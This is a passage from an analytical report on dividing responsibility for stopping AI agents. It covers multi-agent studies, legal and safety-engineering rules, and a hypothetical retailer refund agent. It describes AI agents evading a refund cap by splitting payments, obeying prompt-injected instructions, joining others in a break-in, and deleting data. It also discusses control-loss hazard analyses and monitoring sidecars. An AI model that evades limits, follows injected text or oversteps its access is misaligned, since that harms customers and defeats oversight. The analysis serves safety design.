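The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, stating what the whole program had to achieve. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably. Reviews by separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety.

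In another version, the researchers told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem, whoever had caused it. This didn't close the gap either, nor did a requirement to report concerns to the manager. The volunteer's dilemma would predict something like this, since eight programmers with the same duty are still interchangeable, while a safety lead is the only one assigned the job.

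To test whether diffusion of responsibility was the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did less of all three. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so this is weaker evidence of a cause than their comparison of the set-ups.

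The explanation fits the recommender task less well, because the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap there and the result was not statistically significant. A safety lead alone gained 1.5 points on average across the five models, compared with 8.5 for the lead and document together and 12.4 for a single agent. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, so a firm can't predict how a team will behave from one test or from how advanced its model is.

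The agents in these experiments had to choose between two goals that their principal had set, so the results don't measure how often agents exceed a mandate. The problem was that most of the programmers stayed well within their assigned parts. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that acts on its own initiative outside its scope can also cause harm. Training individual agents to respect limits could therefore make a team worse at noticing problems that no member has been assigned. The safety lead avoids this conflict because its mandate includes checking and changing other agents' work.

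The higher scores also have a drawback. A program can catch more sepsis cases by treating more patients, including many who don't need it, and part of the document's effect seems to have come from making the programmers more cautious. Whether a hospital would prefer the result depends on its budget. Both studies found their clearest gaps in Claude models, and the second study tested no others, so other developers' models may need different remedies.

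Outside the laboratory, one agent in the Hugging Face attack justified continuing partly with the words "peers doing it", according to Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). This goes further than the bystander effect, because the agent took part in the harm rather than just failing to stop it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misconduct that had begun without it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others, which would be a problem for any safety lead that has to overrule its colleagues.

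### Blame without control

Naming one person solves the volunteer's dilemma only if that person can act. Otherwise, they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

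One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light led them to believe it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. The crews did make mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. But an inquiry that stops at those mistakes leaves the misleading light and the sudden handover in place for the next crew.

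The person who approves an agent's actions could easily end up in the same position. If the retailer's overloaded reviewer lets through the deletion of "reports-old", the records will show human approval, and the retailer can blame the loss on one employee's carelessness. Such approval may be worse than none, because the managers who chose the reviewer's workload and the wording of the approval request can believe that someone else has dealt with the risk.

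The crumple zone idea can also excuse people who had real control. A manager who ignored a clear alert shouldn't be able to use it to avoid blame. The alert of 27 June is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't said who had the final decision.

In agent incidents, people can blame the software, a scapegoat that Elish's cases lacked. Railway's chief executive did this after the PocketOS deletion. Blaming a model is kinder than blaming an employee, because the model loses nothing, but it draws attention away from the token and the missing delay just as blaming an employee would.

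A firm can test before an accident whether the person it has named is in control of an agent or would only take the blame. It can have a harmless agent step outside its scope at an inconvenient hour and see whether that person receives the alert, understands it and can stop the agent without asking anyone's permission.

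## Rules for dividing the duty to stop an agent

Somebody has to decide whose job it is to stop an agent before a firm can test whether that person is able to do it. Lawyers, safety engineers and network designers all have rules for assigning such a duty. Most of these rules long predate AI agents, and applying them doesn't always lead to the same party.

To compare them, suppose the retailer deploys a second agent to handle customers' complaints. It can issue refunds, and it can edit the accounts database, which holds customers' addresses, order histories and store credit. It could go wrong in at least four ways:

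- It makes an honest mistake and refunds $900 on a $90 order.
- It misreads its scope. One customer complains about a late parcel, and the agent refunds all 400 customers whose parcels were on the same lorry, at $50 each.
- Somebody hijacks its instructions. A customer's message contains text that looks like an order from head office, and the agent obeys it by sending refunds to a stranger's card. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
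- It deliberately evades a limit. The retailer caps each refund at $100, so the agent pays a $300 refund in three parts to get a complaint closed.

### The cheapest avoider

The best-known legal rule comes from Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) aim to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This suggests that the costs of accidents should fall on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them".

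For the $900 refund, that party looks like the retailer. An engineer might need only an afternoon to make its refund software refuse to pay back more than the customer paid, whereas the developer would have to make the whole model more accurate. But the answer can change when many firms have the same problem. If the developer could fix the fault for $2 million, and 10,000 firms would otherwise spend $500 each on their own checks, the developer's fix would save $3 million overall, though no single firm would see this from its own accounts.

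The cheapest avoider also depends on the kind of failure. Only the retailer knows its policy on late parcels, and it can state that policy in a sentence. The developer can counter the hijacked instruction by training the model to ignore orders in customers' messages, or the retailer can do so by allowing refunds only to the card used for payment. The developer can counter evasion by training the model to respect limits. The retailer can block this particular evasion by capping refunds per order instead of per payment, but only if it anticipates the trick.

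A court can work out afterwards who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but the parties may not know beforehand. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) analyses accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. One of its examples is a person drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank. If neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom the court will blame. Whoever takes care also protects the other from liability, so both take too little care.

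Suppose hijacked refunds would cost customers $5,000 a year, and either the retailer or the company that built the agent's software could prevent them for about $3,000. If each firm expects a 50% chance that the court will blame the other, each expects to pay $2,500. That is less than the cost of prevention, so neither firm acts, although prevention by either one would save about $2,000 overall.

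Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa mainly propose fining any party that breaks a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows. A party can't escape the fine by relying on someone else to take care. They admit that their analysis assumes an ideal regulator and leaves out problems such as capture by industry. They also consider letting a party that takes a precaution recover the cost, since the other party benefits too.

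Their model fits strangers better than business partners. The retailer has contracts with its suppliers, so they can agree in advance who will block refunds to unfamiliar cards. When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act. Here that may well be the developer, because it writes the terms for all its customers and could require them to limit refunds. A small retailer has little hope of renegotiating those terms.

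Some scholars would put much more of the duty on developers. *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) argues that the person closest to an AI-driven accident often appears to be the cheapest avoider but has no real control over the risk. Segal would concentrate liability on whoever is best placed to observe and manage the risk across the whole system. Signs of this include control over training data, model design and monitoring, and a view of how the system performs across a large population. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with caveats, that developers are the least-cost avoiders, but doesn't argue for that view itself.

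This is a good reason not to blame a clerk who approved a bad refund, but a weaker reason to excuse the retailer, which controls the refund limits. Segal's examples are medical AI, self-driving cars and credit scoring, where a doctor, driver or loan officer can't easily put a hard limit on what the system does. The developer's share should be larger when a fault shows up only across thousands of deployments, as the tendency to split payments might.

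Cost can't be the only basis for dividing the duty. If the agent changes an address wrongly, the customer may be the one who can catch the error most easily, since they would recognise it at a glance, but few people would conclude that customers should bear the loss. Calabresi and Melamed treat fairness and the distribution of wealth as separate grounds for deciding who pays.

### Removing the hazard first

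Safety engineers use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures instead of parties. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, then adding physical or technical barriers. Instructions, training and personal caution are near the bottom because they work only if people behave as intended.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that the most effective approaches eliminate hazards or make them much less likely without relying on redundancy. Its suggestions include replacing hazardous materials, removing needless complexity and adding interlocks, which prevent an action until certain conditions hold. For example, connectors that fit together in only one way make some wiring errors impossible.

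The retailer could apply the hierarchy to its refund agent like this:

| Measure | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Eliminate | Remove general access to the accounts database and allow only "record a refund" and "correct an address" |
| Substitute | Offer store credit, which the retailer can cancel until the customer spends it, instead of cash |
| Add a barrier | Limit refunds to the price paid, the original card and a daily total |
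| Rely on procedure | Have a clerk approve unusual refunds |
| Rely on behaviour | Tell the agent the refund policy and trust its training |

In a layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers credit a safeguard only if it works regardless of what caused the problem and whether other safeguards have failed. If an agent approves refunds, a second copy of its model checking them would get little credit, because AI judges built on similar models tend to miss the same actions. A refund limit based on the price paid would get more credit if the agent can't edit the recorded price. If the agent can edit it, the limit depends on the agent's own reliability.

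*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar ordering with a different argument. It argues that training a model to refuse works for dangerous text because the harm is in the text itself. The harm in an action depends on whether the agent is authorized to take it, which the text doesn't show. For example, "Refund $80 on order 4417" looks the same whether or not the agent may issue that refund. The paper therefore recommends giving a program only the permissions its job requires (least privilege), with a mechanical check outside the model.

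The recommendation is sound, but the claim that training can't make an agent's actions safe is too strong. A retailer can tell the model what authority it has, and coding agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions when researchers stated the scope. The better reason for putting the model last is that it may misread or forget a limit it has been given.

The hierarchy can't remove every hazard, because a refund agent must be able to issue refunds. Removing a permission can also move the hazard elsewhere. If the agent has to ask a clerk for every change to the database, the clerk may approve 200 requests a day without reading them. The hierarchy also doesn't settle whether the retailer or its software supplier should build the barrier.

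### Management's duty

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) takes an organisational view of safety, in which each level has a different responsibility. In aviation, for example, manufacturers do most of the work of making aircraft safe, and the American regulator oversees that work. Government has to step in when companies are unwilling or unable to meet their responsibilities to the public. Leveson thinks it is much better for a company's management to take responsibility, because management directly controls design, manufacturing and operations.

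The retailer's senior managers would decide which losses are unacceptable, such as paying a stranger or corrupting customers' records. The customer service manager would turn those decisions into limits and name someone responsible for suspending the agent. Engineers would build the limits and report how often the agent reaches them. A regulator would normally check that this arrangement existed, and would intervene if the retailer refused to set one up.

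Managers can let staff choose their methods, but Leveson insists that managers state their objectives clearly and get feedback on whether staff are meeting them. "Keep customers happy" is a poor objective for a refund agent, because the agent can meet it by splitting a $300 refund into three parts.

Slow review is a reason to give lower levels the authority to stop an agent. If managers review refunds every Friday, someone closer to the work has to be able to stop the agent on Monday. Leveson's example of a public water supply in Ontario shows how quick and slow feedback can work together. Measuring leftover chlorine gives staff an early sign of contamination, while laboratory samples take longer but are more accurate. Similarly, the retailer could watch the hourly refund total and reconcile every refund with its accounts at the end of the month.

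Leveson also describes how teams can each assume that another is responsible for a check. A typing error in the data used to steer a Titan rocket caused the loss of the rocket and the Milstar satellite it carried. Each group thought another was testing the software with the actual data, but none was. The retailer's engineers could make the same mistake by assuming that the developer has tested the model with their refund tool.

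This is the hardest case for Leveson's rule, because managers at more than one firm control the agent. The developer's managers control its training, and the retailer's control its access. Her scheme partly deals with this by having designers give their hazard analyses to the people who operate and maintain the system. Under it, a developer whose tests show that its model splits payments to get around limits has a duty to tell the retailer, even if it can't yet fix the problem.

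### What hazard analyses of AI have found

Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to loss of control over AI. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent in a generic AI laboratory, which they reconstructed from public documents. They considered control lost when people could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They applied three methods in parallel. One treated developers' published safety frameworks as an early design for a control system and looked for missing parts, which revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail but named nobody to keep the access policies up to date, report incidents, or pause and restrict an agent. They named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it.

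Leveson developed another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which an analyst asks how each command in a system could be unsafe. The command to stop the refund agent, for example, could be missing, mistaken, late, or lifted before anyone has fixed the fault. Carlucci and colleagues highlighted the late stop. Staff may correctly decide to end an agent's run but wait too long for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them.

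The third method is to look for harm that arises even when every control works as designed. The researchers found that one set of policies shaped the agent's permissions, the code reviews and the alert thresholds, so pressure to work faster could weaken all three at once. If the model was replaced, the monitors could suddenly be calibrated for the wrong one. Human reviewers, in the researchers' model of the system, tended to read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they might confirm what the agent said it was doing instead of judging the code independently. A clerk could make the same mistake with a refund labelled "customer charged twice" by checking the amount but not whether the customer paid twice.

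Barrett and colleagues produced a more general tool, a set of prompts that help an analyst find AI-specific causes of lost control. The prompts cover the controller's decisions and its picture of the process, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays that connect them. The researchers tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

Neither study measured how often these failures happen or tested whether firms that use such methods have fewer accidents. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, so a company may have assigned duties that they list as missing. They gave no likelihoods, relied on their own judgement, and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns. Their third method assumes that nobody deliberately works around the controls, so it does not cover the refund agent's evasion. Barrett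 and colleagues studied one simple control loop during normal operation. They did not cover teams of agents, systems that modify themselves, or alignment.

The studies are therefore more useful for finding questions than for ranking dangers. One of those questions, who can pause a run, proved to be a good one. Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and after the break-in OpenAI promised to clarify who has that authority.

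### Checking where the harm would occur

Network designers face a related problem, because a message passes through many machines and any of them could check it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with knowledge held by the application at the ends of the system. Checks along the way may improve performance, but they can't replace the check at the end.

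Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, a program may garble it, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. Making the network perfectly reliable removes only one of these threats. The copying program can deal with all of them by reading the finished copy back from the disk, computing a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and comparing it with the original's. It declares the transfer complete if the two match and tries again if they don't.

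A fault at MIT showed what can happen without that last comparison. The network checked each packet as it travelled between gateway computers, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. Programmers who knew about the checks assumed their files were safe. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

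For the refund agent, the most important end is the system that releases the money. It can check that the order exists, the customer paid for it, nobody has already refunded it and the money is going back to the card the customer used. These checks would stop the $900 refund and the payment to a stranger, whatever caused them. They would stop the three-part refund too if the system added up all the refunds on an order. The system should complete the checks before it pays, because a wrong payment is harder to undo than a bad copy of a file.

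Good behaviour before the final check still has value, just as a more reliable network means fewer repeated transfers. Suppose a complaint takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. It will handle about 61% of complaints without an error (0.99⁵⁰). A perfect final check would catch the rest, but those customers would have to wait while the agent started again.

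The argument depends on which end the designer chooses. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes the agent to be the relevant end and argues that it can't reliably block its own leaks, because an attacker can manipulate it. The paper proposes pairing each agent with a separate program, a "sidecar", that intercepts every message and request. The sidecar allows each one, removes sensitive parts, refuses it or asks the user, following policies that the agent can't change. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a slower check of context handles the others.

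A sidecar could stop the refund agent from contacting an unapproved website, which the refund system would have no way to detect. But it could also resemble the gateways at MIT, because it can detect a refund request but can't check whether the customer paid unless somebody connects it to the order records. Saltzer and colleagues accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking information, and they treated this as a separate requirement from an application's own checks.

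No check on individual refunds will catch the 400 payments for late parcels, because each goes to a real customer for a real order and the fault appears only in the total. Saltzer and colleagues mention that a bank's high-level audit can find a withdrawal from the wrong account as well as errors in the underlying database. A monthly audit of the retailer's accounts would likewise find the $20,000, but too late. A daily limit of $2,000 on total refunds would stop the agent after 40 refunds.

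### The refund agent under the four rules

The rules give the clearest results when they treat prevention, detection, stopping and payment as separate duties. The last column shows the likely result under these rules, which may differ from what a court would decide under present law.

| Failure | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who must stop it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: $900 on a $90 order | The retailer, with a limit set by the price paid | The retailer's engineers, through the refund system | The retailer, by having the system refuse the payment | The retailer |
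| Misread scope: 400 refunds for one complaint | The retailer, by stating its policy and setting a daily limit | Customer service staff, from the day's total | A named manager who can suspend refunds | The retailer |
| Hijacked instruction: refunds to a stranger | The developer, through training; the retailer, by allowing only the original card | The retailer, by comparing the cards | The retailer, by refusing the payment and suspending the agent | The retailer first; the developer contributes if it hid a known weakness |
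| Deliberate evasion: one refund in three parts | The developer, through training and testing; the retailer, with a limit per order | The retailer, by adding up payments; the developer, from patterns across its customers | A named manager who can suspend the agent, not just the payment | The retailer first; the developer contributes if its tests had shown the behaviour |

The four rules lead to the most similar conclusions about the honest mistake. All four support a limit set by the price paid, because it is cheap, is a barrier that doesn't depend on behaviour, is under management's control, and operates where the money leaves. They also all support giving the agent two narrow operations, where those are enough, instead of general access to the accounts database. The retailer can adopt both measures without deciding which rule is right.

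The rules differ on whether several parties should act. In the situation Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa studied, one party's care is enough, so anything the other spends is wasted. Leveson's approach and the hierarchy of controls both allow for several protections. The value of a second check depends on how much the first one misses and how much of that the second would catch. Suppose bad refunds would cost $100,000 a year and a first check stops 95% of that loss. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining $5,000 is worth up to $4,000 a year. If it mostly misses the same refunds as the first and catches only 10%, it is worth up to $500.

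The cheapest measure can also differ from the most reliable one. Rebuilding the database connection might cost $20,000, while a clerk could review the agent's edits for $2,000 a year. The cheapest-avoider principle would favour the clerk if bad edits were rare and easy to correct. A safety engineer would still prefer the new connection, because the clerk's attention will fade and the retailer's estimate of a rare loss may be badly wrong. The engineer has the stronger case when an edit could do lasting damage, such as erasing the only record of a customer's credit, but the clerk's review is good enough for errors like misspelt addresses.

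The sharpest conflict is over deliberate evasion. The developer is probably best placed to change the model's tendency to evade, but it can't see one retailer's refunds as they happen, so the retailer has to stop them. Making the retailer pay for everything gives the developer less reason to fix the model, while making the developer pay gives the retailer less reason to add up payments by order. Splitting the cost preserves some of each party's incentive but brings back the uncertainty that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa warn about, unless a contract fixes the shares beforehand.

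A contract also helps because people don't reliably assign an AI system's share of the blame to one party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a case about a leaked manuscript. Three participants each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the firm that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI itself. An AI system can't pay, so others must cover its 15%. If the deploying firm covers all of it, the victim's share stays at 10%. If a juror scales up the other three shares until they total 100%, the victim's share rises to about 12%. On a $100,000 loss, the victim would lose roughly another $2,000 in compensation because of the AI's fault.
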